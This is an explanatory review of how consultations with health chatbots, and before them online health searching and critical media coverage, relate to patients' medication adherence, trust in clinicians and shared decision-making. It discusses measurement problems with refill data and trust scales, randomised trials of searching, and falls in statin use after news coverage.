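# How medical consultations with chatbots affect patients' adherence and trust in clinicians

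## What adherence, trust and shared decision-making mean and how they are measured

Chatbots are programs built on large language models that answer health questions in conversation. Between appointments, patients ask them what a symptom means, whether a test result is worrying, or whether to go on with a medicine. Many of these patients have also agreed a treatment with a clinician. A chatbot's answers could affect their adherence, meaning how far their behaviour matches that treatment. The answers could also affect how far patients trust their clinicians and who makes the decisions. Health researchers studied adherence, trust and decision-making long before chatbots existed, but most of the questionnaires and records they use to measure them have known faults.

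A doctor might prescribe a 58-year-old woman with high cholesterol a statin, a medicine that lowers cholesterol and so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. They agree that she will take one tablet a day and come back in three months. After two weeks, her thighs ache. Her appointment is eleven weeks away, so she asks a chatbot whether the tablets are causing the pain. By that evening she may have decided to keep taking them, to skip a few days and see whether the pain eases, to stop, or to phone the surgery.

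### Adherence

*Medication nonadherence* (Chapman and Chan, 2025) starts from the World Health Organization's 2003 definition of adherence as the extent to which a person's behaviour "corresponds with agreed recommendations from a healthcare provider". By this definition, a patient who told her doctor that she did not want a statin, and then did not collect the prescription, is not nonadherent, because she never agreed to take it. But her pharmacy records will look the same as those of a patient who agreed to take the drug and then did not collect it.

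Researchers divide adherence into three phases, described in *Reimbursed medication adherence enhancing interventions in 12 european countries*. Initiation is when the patient takes the first dose. Implementation is how closely the patient's dosing matches the prescribed regimen during treatment. Discontinuation is when the patient stops taking the medication. The time from the first dose to the last is called persistence.

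The woman with the aching thighs has already started her treatment. Skipping a few days would be a problem of implementation, while quitting would end her persistence. Chapman and Chan cite a review of 33 studies in which a quarter of patients with a new prescription for high blood lipids never collected it. Across treatments, they report that about a fifth of patients never start, and that 30 to 50 per cent of those who do start don't take the medicine as prescribed. Over long follow-up, in some conditions, 80 to 100 per cent eventually stop. They also report that stopping is often a considered decision, and that side effects lead to it most strongly when the patient did not expect them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unexpected ache is probably deciding whether to stop.

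The cheapest way to measure adherence is to ask patients. Self-report scales such as the five-item Medication Adherence Report Scale take little time and can reveal reasons for non-adherence, but patients overstate how well they adhere. In a recent American study that Chapman and Chan describe, urine tests contradicted 12 to 15 per cent of the people who reported taking every dose of their HIV-prevention pills. A review of adherence questionnaires for cardiovascular disease also found none that covered starting treatment. Answers depend, too, on what patients believe their instructions were. If a chatbot has persuaded a patient that taking her statin every other day is acceptable, she may sincerely report that she takes it as she should. Intended compliance, which is what a patient says she will do with a clinician's advice, is a weaker measure still because she has not yet acted on it.

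Pharmacy records avoid the problem of flattering answers. The usual measure is the proportion of days covered, the share of days in a period on which the patient had the medicine in hand:

proportion of days covered = (days with medicine in hand ÷ days in the period) × 100

Tichopád, Donin and colleagues (2025), in *Statin adherence improves with age and subsequent treatment sequences*, add the standard rule that an early refill counts from the day after the old pack should run out, so that collecting early does not inflate the score. Suppose the woman collects 30 tablets on each of days 1, 26 and 76 of a 90-day period. The first pack covers days 1 to 30. The second, collected five days early, covers days 31 to 60. She then has nothing until day 76, and only 15 days of the third pack fall inside the period. She is therefore covered for 75 of the 90 days, or 83 per cent. The table compares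 this with two versions in which the ache makes her stop after day 14.

| What she does over 90 days | Days covered | Proportion of days covered | Days on which she took a tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects 30 tablets on days 1, 26 and 76; takes one daily while she has them | 75 | 83% | 75 |
| Collects 30 tablets on day 1; stops after day 14 | 30 | 33% | 14 |
| Collects 90 tablets on day 1; stops after day 14 | 90 | 100% | 14 |

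In the last row, the patient has a perfect score even though she has taken no statin for eleven weeks. Refill data show only that a patient has the medicine, so a large pack can hide that she stopped taking it early, as she might after a conversation with a chatbot.

Adherence figures also depend on the analyst's choices. *Non-Adherence to Statin Treatment in Older Patients with Peripheral Arterial Disease* uses the whole follow-up as the denominator for patients who stay on treatment, but only the days before stopping for those who quit. This separates missed doses from stopping, but it would give the woman in the second row a score of 100 per cent instead of 33. *Adherence to secondary preventive treatment following myocardial infarction* allows a grace period of 45 days after a pack should have run out, so with 30 tablets she would not count as having stopped until day 75. Tichopád and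 colleagues left out patients with a single statin claim and no follow-up, so a person who gave up during the first pack would not appear in their results. Among the 890,180 established Czech statin users who remained, between 61 and 65 per cent (the paper gives both figures) reached 80 per cent of days covered. That is the usual threshold for adherence, but there is little support for it. Chapman and Chan report that thresholds in the literature range from 46 to 92 per cent.

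Electronic pill bottles measure adherence more directly because they log the date and time of each opening. However, they cost more and cannot show that the patient swallowed the tablet.

### Trust in the clinician and second-guessing

Trust in a clinician is a patient's confidence in the clinician's competence, honesty and goodwill. Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall (2005), in *Development of abbreviated measures to assess patient trust in a physician*, add risk to this definition, calling trust "the optimistic acceptance of a vulnerable situation". They point out that without vulnerability there is no need for trust. Weber (2024), in *Measuring trust in one's physician*, explains that trust differs from satisfaction because it concerns the future. A patient may remember a pleasant consultation and still doubt that her doctor would take an ache seriously.

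Dugan and colleagues produced the short form of the Wake Forest scale, one of the two most common instruments. It has five statements, including whether the doctor is thorough, is honest about the treatment options, and puts their own convenience ahead of the patient's needs. Patients rate each from 1 to 5, for a total between 5 and 25. The average in a national American telephone sample was 20.4, slightly better than "agree" on every statement. Scores that start so high leave little room to detect an improvement.

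The wording is a bigger problem for anyone studying chatbots, because two of the five statements are about trusting the doctor *completely*. A patient who thinks as well of her doctor as ever, but now regularly looks things up, might reasonably give both a lower rating. A fall in the total score can therefore mean that patients have less confidence in their doctors or only that they defer to them less, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

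Trust scores also depend on which doctors the question is about. On a parallel scale about doctors in general, the average was 15.0, more than five points lower. Surveys that ask about "doctors" and surveys that ask about "your doctor" therefore measure different things, and the results of one can't replace those of the other. The scales' reliability also varies between samples. *Examining associations between medical fear and perceptions of provider trust* reports that the ten-item Wake Forest scale had an internal consistency of 0.52 in a sample of college-attending young adults, against 0.93 in the original validation, which means the young adults' answers to the ten items were only weakly related to one another. Of the 225 articles Weber screened, 49 used a scale the researchers had created themselves, with little or no testing.

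Second-guessing means checking, doubting or overriding a clinician's advice after comparing it with another source. It has no established scale, so researchers ask related questions instead. Dugan and colleagues asked whether people had ever sought a second opinion because of concerns about their care, and found lower trust among those who had. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) asked Chinese chatbot users how closely the chatbot's assessment had matched the physician's.

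Neither question measures whether the patient was right to doubt. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a radiating pain that a chatbot said could fit shingles. The first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second physician later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, no breast disease was found, and the patient trusted the first physician less. The patient's doubt was reasonable, but the breast examination arguably was too.

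### Shared decision-making and decisional conflict

In shared decision-making, the clinician and patient compare the options and choose together in light of the patient's values. The woman on the statin could wait and see, take a lower dose, try a different statin or another kind of medicine, or take no medicine. The choice depends partly on facts her doctor knows better, such as how much the drug lowers her risk, and partly on things only she can say, such as how much the aching bothers her.

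A chatbot can suggest a treatment option that the patient then raises with a clinician. Another of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a flare-up of gum disease at night, and a chatbot mentioned irrigation as a possible alternative to extraction. The next day, the dentist proposed extraction. The patient, who dreaded it, asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The account does not establish whether irrigation was the better treatment, but the patient's fear did influence the decision.

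Researchers usually measure how far a decision was shared by asking patients afterwards or scoring recordings of the consultation. A related measure is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor published in 1995. Its sixteen statements cover whether the patient feels informed, clear about her values, supported, certain, and content with the choice. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more conflict, or uncertainty about what to do.

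The scale measures how a choice feels to the person making it. If a chatbot tells the woman flatly that statins cause muscle pain and that she should stop taking them, she could score close to zero and still be wrong. If a doctor then explains that the ache may have another cause, that might raise her score for a while but improve her decision.

### How closely trust and communication go with adherence

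Patients who trust their clinicians more tend to follow treatment better, but the association is weak. Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, pooled 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between trust and health outcomes of all kinds (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Much of that comes from patients' satisfaction, which had a correlation of 0.57 with trust. For health behaviours, the category that includes adherence, the correlation was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation between patients. For objective outcomes such as blood pressure, it was −0.02, which is effectively zero. Better-conducted studies tended to find smaller associations.

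Pharmacy refills show a similar pattern. The Diabetes Study of Northern California classed 30 per cent of patients as poor adherers because they lacked enough medicine on more than a fifth of days. According to the American College of Physicians (2013), poor adherence was 6 percentage points more common among patients who rated their clinicians low for confidence and trust, and 4 points more common among those who rated them low for involving patients in decisions. Clinicians may not notice poor adherence. A researcher quoted in UCSF's *Communication is Key to Medication Adherence* (2013) said the 30 per cent were not necessarily taking their medicines the way their doctors thought. *Distrust in the Health Care System and Adherence to Direct-Acting Antiviral Therapy* reports a gap of similar size among people with hepatitis C who inject drugs. Those with high distrust of the health system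 took their medicine on about five fewer days in a twelve-week course.

The older evidence on clinicians' communication looks stronger than the newer evidence. *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Haskard Zolnierek and DiMatteo, 2009) combined 106 correlational studies and 21 experiments. The risk of non-adherence was 19 per cent higher among patients whose physician communicated poorly, and training physicians in communication multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.62. If half of patients would adhere without the training, about 62 per cent would adhere with it.

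*Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covered studies published since 2014 and could not confirm the experimental finding. Its cross-sectional studies showed a correlation of 0.35 between communication and adherence. Its six randomised trials, which involved pharmacists and nurses as well as physicians, gave a standardised difference of 0.42. The interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93, which is compatible with no effect or a large one. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* found that better communication at discharge raised adherence by 24 per cent in relative terms, but it also found signs that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished.

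Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between surveys and trials. Eighteen of the 24 studies that Keshtkar and colleagues reviewed relied on self-reported adherence, and a patient who likes her doctor may rate both the doctor and her own adherence generously. Causation can also run in reverse, because a treatment that works can make patients trust the person who prescribed it. People who reliably take their tablets also differ from other people in ways unrelated to the tablets. Chapman and Chan cite an example in which patients who faithfully took a placebo had an odds ratio for death of 0.56 compared with non-adherers, almost the same as the 0.55 for those who faithfully took the real drug.

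This suggests that chatbots would have only a modest effect on adherence through trust alone. If the 0.14 is accurate and entirely causal, a drop of one standard deviation in trust (about three points on the short Wake Forest scale) would lower adherence by 0.14 standard deviations. A chatbot seems more likely to affect whether the woman takes her tablets by changing her beliefs about statins. Chapman and Chan identify beliefs about treatment as one of the more consistent drivers of non-adherence.

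### Warranted and unwarranted non-adherence

Every measure of adherence uses the prescription as the standard, but prescriptions are sometimes wrong. Non-adherence is warranted when a clinician who knew all the facts, including what the patient wants, would agree with it. It is unwarranted when the patient gives up a benefit she wants for a mistaken reason.

Suppose the woman's statin is simvastatin, and in the sixth week an out-of-hours doctor who has not seen her medication list prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. Doctors should not prescribe the two together, because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the rising level in the blood can destroy muscle tissue. If a chatbot points this out, and she pauses the statin and calls a pharmacist, her adherence falls but she is safer. Suppose instead that she had a heart attack last year, and her thighs ache because she spent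 the weekend digging. The chatbot lists statins among the causes of muscle pain, so she stops taking hers permanently without telling anyone and loses protection she needs.

These cases look the same in a refill record. Some researchers try to separate a patient's own decision to stop from one made jointly with a clinician. *Longitudinal analysis of safety and medication adherence of patients* counts both as discontinuation, while *Persistence to extended adjuvant endocrine therapy following Breast Cancer Index (BCI) testing* treats women who stopped on medical advice as persistent, so the two studies could classify the same patient differently. Medical facts alone cannot settle some other cases. For example, a person at low risk may understand what a statin offers and still prefer not to take a tablet every day, a choice that shared decision-making exists to allow.

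Trust, too, can help or harm a patient. *Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence* reports evidence that trust in physicians helps patients continue a medicine despite side effects. This benefits a patient who has a mild ache from a well-chosen statin. But severe pain, weakness and dark urine are signs of serious muscle damage, and if a patient with these symptoms waits for her next appointment because she trusts her doctor's plan, her kidneys could fail.

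## What studies of online health searching found about trust and the consultation

Before chatbots, many patients looked up health information with search engines, websites and forums. Since about 2000, researchers have studied how this online health searching affects the relationship between patients and doctors. Many doctors worried that it would cause arguments and reduce trust. In most surveys, though, few patients or doctors reported harm, and more said that searching had helped or made no difference. Nearly all of these studies asked people what they thought the effect had been. Two randomised trials instead measured the effect and found none.

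People who search online first may still trust their doctor more than the internet. Ferris, in *Increased Internet Use for Health Information*, summarises an American national survey of 6,369 people from 2002 and 2003. In it, 49.5 per cent wanted to ask a physician first, but only 10.9 per cent had done so, while 48.6 per cent had gone online first. Respondents still trusted physicians more than any other source.

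### The two systematic reviews

*Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) reviews 18 studies published between 2000 and 2015, selected from more than 4,000 records. Seven were surveys, nine relied on interviews, two combined methods, and none was a randomised trial. The smallest involved 15 British women deciding about hormone replacement therapy, and the largest involved 5,078 respondents to an American national survey.

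Patients in these studies mostly said they searched to take part in decisions about their care, and their trust in doctors stayed high. Reading beforehand helped them understand the doctor's terms and ask better questions. Some felt more confident in a doctor's advice after checking it. The doctor-patient relationship tended to improve when patients could discuss what they had found, when the doctor was receptive, and when the two already got on well. It tended to suffer when the doctor dismissed the information or seemed threatened by it, when the two interpreted it differently, or when the patient valued a website above the doctor's judgement.

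Tan and Goonawardene excluded two studies because they dealt only with searching after a consultation. This is unfortunate because a patient who checks what the doctor said is much closer to second-guessing the doctor than one who is preparing for an appointment.

Luo, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Online Health Information Seeking on Physician-Patient Relationships*, reviewed 53 papers published up to August 2021, including some in Chinese. They classed 31 as showing a positive effect on the relationship, 14 as neutral or mixed, and 8 as negative. The positive majority comes from a method called vote counting, which weights each paper equally regardless of how many people took part or how large the effect was.

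Luo and colleagues' count of positive and neutral papers is also doubtful in places. They class a survey of 1,039 Italian parents as positive, although most of the parents who searched online saw no effect on the relationship, 13.4 per cent saw a good effect and 8.1 per cent a bad one. Four of the positive papers each list a sample of 336 people, 180 of them women, so they probably report the same survey. Two other papers each list 446 people, 224 of them women, but one is counted as positive and the other as neutral. The two reviews are also not independent, since 17 of Tan and Goonawardene's 18 studies appear to be among the 53 that Luo and colleagues reviewed.

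Six of the eight negative papers come from China, including one from Hong Kong. Four of those six use national surveys with more than 70,000 respondents in total, whereas the 31 positive papers together have about 15,000 patients. If Luo and colleagues had counted people instead of papers, they would have found more evidence of harm than of benefit.

That count would also be misleading because at least two of the national surveys related trust to the time people spent on the internet for any purpose. Luo and colleagues attribute the decline in trust partly to news about medical corruption, malpractice and disputes, as well as to poor information and very short consultations. Reading about a malpractice scandal may well lower someone's trust in doctors as a group, if not in their own doctor, but it is different from looking up a side effect.

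### What doctors and patients reported

Doctors were less pessimistic than the early warnings suggested. In the winter of 2000–01, Murray, Lo and colleagues surveyed 1,050 American physicians for *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (2003), and 85 per cent had seen a patient bring internet information to a visit. They asked half the sample about the last time this had happened, rather than let physicians choose their most memorable case, and 430 had a case to report. Of these, 38 per cent thought the information had improved their relationship with the patient, 54 per cent thought it had made no difference, and 8 per cent thought it had made the relationship worse.

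The strongest predictor of a worse relationship was the physician's feeling that the patient was challenging their authority. Of the physicians who felt challenged, 35 per cent reported a worse relationship, compared with 3 per cent of the others. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a worse relationship were 14.9 times as high among physicians who felt challenged. The confidence interval is wide (5.5 to 40.5) because only about 30 physicians reported any worsening. The accuracy of the information was not an independent predictor, but an inappropriate request was, and inaccurate information may often lead to one. All the answers came from physicians, and a doctor who found a patient irritating might report both a challenge and a damaged relationship.

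When physicians thought a request was inappropriate for the patient's health, they still met it fully in 4 per cent of cases and partly in 59 per cent. None of the physicians who did everything the patient wanted reported a worse relationship, compared with 27 per cent of those who refused. A doctor who agrees to an unnecessary test may therefore keep a patient's goodwill but give her worse care.

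Cocco, Zordan and colleagues (2018), in *Dr Google in the ED*, surveyed 400 adults in two Melbourne emergency departments. About a third (34.8 per cent) had looked up their current problem online before coming in, typically for around 20 minutes. The 196 people who regularly searched for health information also answered nine questions about how searching affected their dealings with clinicians. By the researchers' scoring, searching had a positive effect for 77 per cent of them. Most also said that online information never or rarely made them doubt a diagnosis or treatment (79 per cent) or change a treatment plan (91 per cent).

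The 77 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The questionnaire has nine items, each scored from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any total above the midpoint of 27 as positive. Seven items are favourable statements about searching, and the other two are unfavourable and reverse-scored. A respondent who ticked "agree" for every item would score 7 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 32 and count as someone whom searching had helped. The actual average was 30.3. The researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves because they found no existing measure, and they have not formally validated it.

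The table sets these results beside two of the patient surveys from the reviews.

| Who judged the effect on the relationship or consultation | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American physicians, about their latest patient with internet information | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Australian cancer patients | 24% | 40% | 8% |
| Italian parents who had searched | 13% | most | 8% |
| Melbourne emergency patients who searched regularly | 77% | 7% | 16% |

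The share reporting harm is fairly low in every row. Seçkin (2014) found a similarly low share in an American sample, where 64 of 703 respondents (9.1 per cent) strongly agreed that their interactions with providers had become strained. The share reporting a benefit ranges from 13 to 77 per cent, and differences in how researchers worded the question probably explain much of that range.

### Disclosure and how clinicians respond

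Rates of disclosure, meaning how often patients tell their clinician what they have found online, vary greatly between studies. Tan and Goonawardene report that only a quarter of the Italian parents who searched had discussed the results with their doctor, compared with 72.5 per cent of searchers at a Saudi outpatient clinic.

In interviews, Swiss patients described five ways of using what they had read online, three of which keep the reading from the doctor. Suppose the woman on the statin has found a forum thread about muscle damage. She could bring a printout or tell her doctor what she read. She could ask "could it be the tablets?" without saying why she wonders, or suggest a different drug as if it were her own idea. Or she could say nothing and compare the doctor's answer with the thread, and the doctor would have no way of knowing that she was second-guessing it.

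Patients who didn't tell their doctor about their online searches most often feared that the doctor would feel challenged. Cancer patients in Taiwan, where the relationship between doctor and patient is strongly hierarchical, were careful not to offend their doctors. Other patients had already met resistance, such as very short answers or a remark that discouraged further questions. Some were embarrassed because they didn't feel able to explain what they had read, and some ran out of time or forgot. Having a relative present or being asked by the doctor helped Canadians aged 50 and over to bring up what they had read.

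Patients who expect clinicians to dislike their online research are sometimes right. Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, asked 31 emergency clinicians in Baltimore whether they liked it when patients brought in results from internet searches. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), the median answer was 16.5. Most of the physicians Murray and colleagues surveyed had encouraged patients to look for information, but 38 per cent said the most recent patient to bring some in had made the visit less efficient.

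The clinician's response seems to matter a great deal. Tan and Goonawardene describe a telephone survey of 3,209 American adults in which patients who took information to a doctor generally reported a good effect, provided that the doctor communicated well and did not seem threatened. When the doctor seemed threatened, 49 per cent were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation. In a study of 120 American rheumatology patients, both patients and physicians were more satisfied with appointments in which information the patient had found online came up, even if the patient did not say where it came from. This suggests that discussing the information may matter more than mentioning the search.

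If the woman's doctor says that her ache is probably harmless, and she does not mention that she read otherwise on the forum, she may trust the doctor less, and the doctor will not know that there is anything to explain. Tan and Goonawardene raise this possibility, but none of the studies they review followed patients over time to see whether it happens.

Some of the apparent benefit of a receptive doctor may come from trust that existed before the conversation. In interviews with 26 patients with schizophrenia in Vienna, those who already had a good relationship with their doctor mostly judged the doctor's reaction as positive, even when it was evasive or openly critical of their searching. Patients also choose whether to discuss their findings. At the Saudi clinic, 71.7 per cent of those who did thought it had helped the relationship, but the patients who kept quiet may have had good reason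 to expect a worse result.

### Whether searching lowers trust or low trust leads to searching

Some patients go online because they are dissatisfied with a doctor. Li, Orrange and colleagues (2014), in *Reasons for and predictors of patients’ online health information seeking*, surveyed 311 members of an online support community who had seen a doctor in the previous 30 days. Four-fifths had gone online afterwards to learn more. The most common reason was curiosity, but 40 per cent of the searchers gave at least one reason critical of the doctor. Thirty per cent said the doctor had left out information they should have received, 23 per cent said the care was not as good as it should have been, and 14 per cent said the doctor might have said something inaccurate.

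Patients who rated their doctor as more patient-centred (better at drawing out and understanding their concerns) had 0.45 times the odds of searching afterwards. Ignoring the statistical adjustments, that means roughly 73 per cent of them searched, compared with 86 per cent of those who gave lower ratings. An earlier analysis of American national survey data, cited by Li and colleagues, also found more searching among people who thought their clinicians communicated poorly.

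These results make it likely that dissatisfaction causes some searching, but they don't rule out that searching also causes dissatisfaction. Patients rated the doctor up to a month after the visit, when most had already searched, so what they read could have lowered the rating. Li and colleagues also suggest that a third factor, such as personality, could make people both harder to satisfy and more eager to search. Members of a health forum, most of them women and many in poor health, are also unusually likely to search regardless of what their doctor does.

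Distrust can be more common among patients who search online even if searching does not affect trust. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 patients already distrust their doctor. If 80 per cent of them search and 40 per cent of the others do, 160 of the 480 searchers (33 per cent) will distrust their doctor, compared with 40 of the 520 non-searchers (8 per cent). A survey would find distrust about four times as common among searchers, although searching changed nobody's mind.

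The bias can just as easily make searching look beneficial. Many people search because they are confident, well informed and keen to take part in their care, and they may get on better with doctors whether or not they search. In the Melbourne survey, people who felt more able to find and judge online health information were more likely to search before coming in and more positive about the effects of searching. The mostly favourable findings in the two reviews are therefore no better evidence of causation than the unfavourable ones from China.

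A survey that measured trust before and after people searched would at least show whether trust or searching changed first. Tan and Goonawardene recommend surveys in several waves, along with field experiments. Randomly assigning people to search or not is better still, because the two groups should start with about the same level of trust, and a clear difference afterwards can be attributed to the search.

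### Two randomised trials

Together, the two trials assigned about 660 emergency patients to search or not to search online before seeing a clinician. Martin and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, recruited 300 people with new, non-urgent symptoms. While they waited, a third searched on Google with its special health features, a third searched with those features switched off, and a third did not search. The groups did not differ in satisfaction, communication, feeling of connection or shared decision-making, as reported by either patients or clinicians.

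The trial added little searching. Patients searched for a median of less than four minutes, and 46 per cent of the whole sample had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, so the trial was partly comparing people who had searched with people who had searched a little more. Only 13 patients mentioned anything they had found online, so the trial mostly tested searches that the clinician never heard about. Clinicians thought that those 13 had improved shared decision-making, but there were far too few of them to affect the averages.

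The other trial, *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025), assigned walk-in patients at three Berlin emergency sites either to usual care or to use Ada, an app that asks set questions about symptoms and then suggests possible causes and how urgent they are. Ada calculated its suggestions from a fixed medical knowledge base, so it was not a chatbot. Staff made a printed summary of the results available directly to the physician, who was free to ignore it.

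Among the 363 patients in the main analysis, satisfaction with the physician interaction averaged 78.5 out of 100 with the app and 80.8 without it. The estimated difference was −2.4 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 1.1. The researchers had decided before the trial that a 5-point difference would matter clinically. The result is therefore good evidence that the app did not improve satisfaction by a worthwhile amount, but it does not rule out a modest decline. Physicians rarely reported that a patient had questioned their authority (2 of 188 encounters with the app and 4 of 184 without it).

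Yet 40 per cent of the patients who used the app believed that it had improved the interaction, 58 per cent saw no effect and 2 per cent thought it had done harm. If the researchers had surveyed only the users, as Cocco and colleagues did, they could have reported a clear benefit. This is the best reason to distrust the surveys' favourable percentages, because people may believe that looking something up improved their consultation when they would have been just as satisfied without it.

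Both trials took place in emergency care, where patients usually see a doctor they have never met, and both excluded patients who came about a problem they already knew they had. They measured satisfaction after one visit, not trust. Neither tested a situation like that of the woman on the statin, who might read about her tablets for several weeks before her next appointment. The claim that a receptive doctor makes searching beneficial is the most useful practical finding in the two reviews, but it still depends on surveys and interviews, because neither trial randomly varied how clinicians responded. A trial could test it by having some clinicians, chosen at random, ask every patient what they had read.

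### Cyberchondria

Cyberchondria is health anxiety that online searching triggers or worsens. It could affect the consultation, because an anxious patient may be hard to reassure. In the Melbourne survey, 40 per cent of regular searchers agreed that gathering health information online made them worried or anxious.

Searching can also make people less anxious. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 515 Microsoft employees in which 38.5 per cent said that online health information had made them anxious, while 50.3 per cent said that looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. Among patients waiting for appointments at a gastroenterology clinic, 77 per cent of those who had searched reported no change in anxiety, 21 per cent an increase and 2 per cent a decrease. The review notes that people reassured by a search may never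 book an appointment, so clinic samples probably overstate how much searching increases anxiety.

As with distrust, it is hard to tell whether anxiety is a cause or an effect of searching. In the survey by Li and colleagues, patients who left an appointment more worried than before had about five times the odds of searching afterwards, although the interval was wide (1.4 to 19.8). Neither randomised trial found that searching or using the app increased anxiety. This is reassuring about a few minutes of use in a waiting room, but it is weak evidence about the effect on a worried person who searches for the same symptom every night.

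## What outside health information did to adherence before chatbots

The two randomised trials of online searching ended with the consultation, so neither could show whether patients then took their medicines. Surveys give conflicting results on whether people who search online follow treatment better or worse. Studies of prescription records more consistently link outside information to slightly lower adherence. Patients became slightly more likely to stop taking statins after the media criticised the drugs, and Swedes with a doctor in the family followed prescribing guidelines slightly less often than others. Trials of decision aids, which set out the options with their benefits and harms, have not shown a similar fall, but few measured adherence.

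### Surveys of online searching

*The Impact of Internet Health Information on Patient Compliance* (Laugesen, Hassanein and Yuan, 2015) surveyed 225 Canadian adults who had recently seen a physician about a significant health problem and had also looked it up online. Respondents rated their own compliance, their physician and the information they had found. Those who rated the information one standard deviation higher reported compliance 0.05 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.44 for the physician rating. Almost all of the small effect of information came through agreement between patient and physician. People who rated the information higher agreed slightly more with their physician about the problem and its treatment, and people who agreed more reported higher compliance.

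Laugesen and colleagues surveyed only patients who had searched for health information online. Among them, the quality of the information, as they judged it, made little difference to adherence. Without non-searchers for comparison, the survey doesn't really support the conclusion that physicians "can relax" about patients' use of the internet. A patient might also rate a website highly because it agreed with her doctor.

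In *Online health information behaviour and its association with statin adherence*, Lim, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied people more like the woman with the aching thighs. For two months, 233 Malaysian statin patients used a phone app to log the health information they came across, and 91 of them searched for some of it online. At the end, the searchers were more worried about statins, and patients who were more worried reported lower adherence. The estimated effect of searching on adherence through worry was −0.11 in standardised units, just reaching statistical significance. Lim and colleagues found no sign that searching affected adherence in any other way. Searchers trusted their doctors about as much as other patients did (4.1 against 4.2 out of 5), so lost trust probably does not explain the difference.

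However, patients may well have worried before they searched. Lim and colleagues measured worry and adherence only at the end of the two months, and they suggest that patients with concerns about statins may be the ones who look for information.

In a much larger survey, people who searched for health information online more often had higher adherence scores. Xu, Jia and Wu (2026), in *Associations and Pathways Between Online Health Information–Seeking Behavior and Patient Adherence*, interviewed 7,004 rural Chinese residents. Each step in search frequency, from never to occasionally to frequently, went with a score 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. But the score came from a single question about how willing people were to change their behaviour on a clinician's advice, so it measured intended compliance. The association was weaker among people who used search engines or short-video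 apps and stronger among users of hospital websites, although only 39 people used those.

*Internet and WeChat used by patients with Crohn's disease in China* also reports a favourable result. Internet access and income predicted better adherence on a questionnaire, and 87 per cent of the patients said something they had read online would not make them question their doctor's decision.

All four surveys relied on self-report. As with trust, much of the disagreement is probably because people search for different reasons. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier systematic review whose results were also mixed and varied with the condition and the medicine. They cite a Danish survey in which patients who looked for health information in the media before seeing their doctor were more likely to stop taking statins.

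### Statin use after critical media coverage

A television programme makes it easier to separate the effect of health information from the traits of people who look for it. It reaches many patients in the same week, including some who had no worries beforehand, and researchers can compare everyone's prescriptions before and after the broadcast.

On 24 and 31 October 2013, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed a two-part report on its science programme *Catalyst*. The report questioned the link between cholesterol and heart disease, and suggested that statins did less good and more harm than patients had been led to believe. Nearly 1.5 million people watched each part. The broadcaster later withdrew the report, mainly because it had breached impartiality standards.

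In *The crux of the matter*, Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues (2015) followed weekly statin dispensing to 191,833 Australians, most of them older or on low incomes. After the broadcast, dispensing fell an estimated 2.6 per cent (interval 1.4 to 3.8) below the level predicted from earlier trends and seasonal patterns, and it had not recovered when the data ended eight months later. Dispensing of stomach-acid medicines, which similar people take, did not change, so a general drop in pharmacy visits is an unlikely explanation.

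The number of people who stopped their statins rose by 28.8 per cent in the week of the first broadcast. The increase was small in absolute terms, from about 1.8 per cent of users in a normal month to the equivalent of about 2.3 per cent, and it faded over 18 weeks. Schaffer and colleagues estimate that 28,784 extra Australians stopped, or roughly 1.2 per cent of statin users by their figures. The rest of the fall in dispensing presumably came from people who never started or who collected their tablets less regularly.

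In the same data, dispensing also fell by 2.0 per cent after an earlier news story, in March 2012, linked statins to diabetes and dementia. It took a year to return to the expected level.

In the United Kingdom, two articles in *The BMJ* in October 2013 set off a similar argument, and press coverage peaked the following March. Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, used general practice records covering about 7 per cent of the population. They counted patients as having stopped if they had no new prescription within 28 days of the old one running out. After the coverage, the odds of stopping rose by 11 per cent among people taking statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and by 12 per cent among those who already had cardiovascular disease. Over the whole study, about 8 per cent of prescriptions in the first group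 ended without a renewal, and an 11 per cent rise in the odds would take that to about 9 per cent.

Matthews and colleagues estimate that about 219,000 extra patients across the country stopped taking statins in the six months after the coverage. The rate of stopping then returned to normal. That rate counts only new stoppers, so it does not show how many patients restarted. Based on another study, they assume that about two-thirds of those who stopped restarted within a year.

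After the coverage, the odds of stopping statins rose by 23 per cent among people who had been prescribed them continuously for more than a year, and by 10 per cent among other users. Newly eligible patients were as likely to start a statin as before. But doctors also recorded fewer cardiovascular risk scores, so some patients may never have had the conversation in which a doctor would have offered them a statin.

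Two checks suggest that the coverage was responsible. Prescriptions for glaucoma drugs, which people also take for years for prevention, did not change. Matthews and colleagues also found no effect when they analysed the data as if the coverage had happened a year earlier. Some other event that affected only statins could still explain the result, and the records do not show whether patients or their doctors decided to stop treatment.

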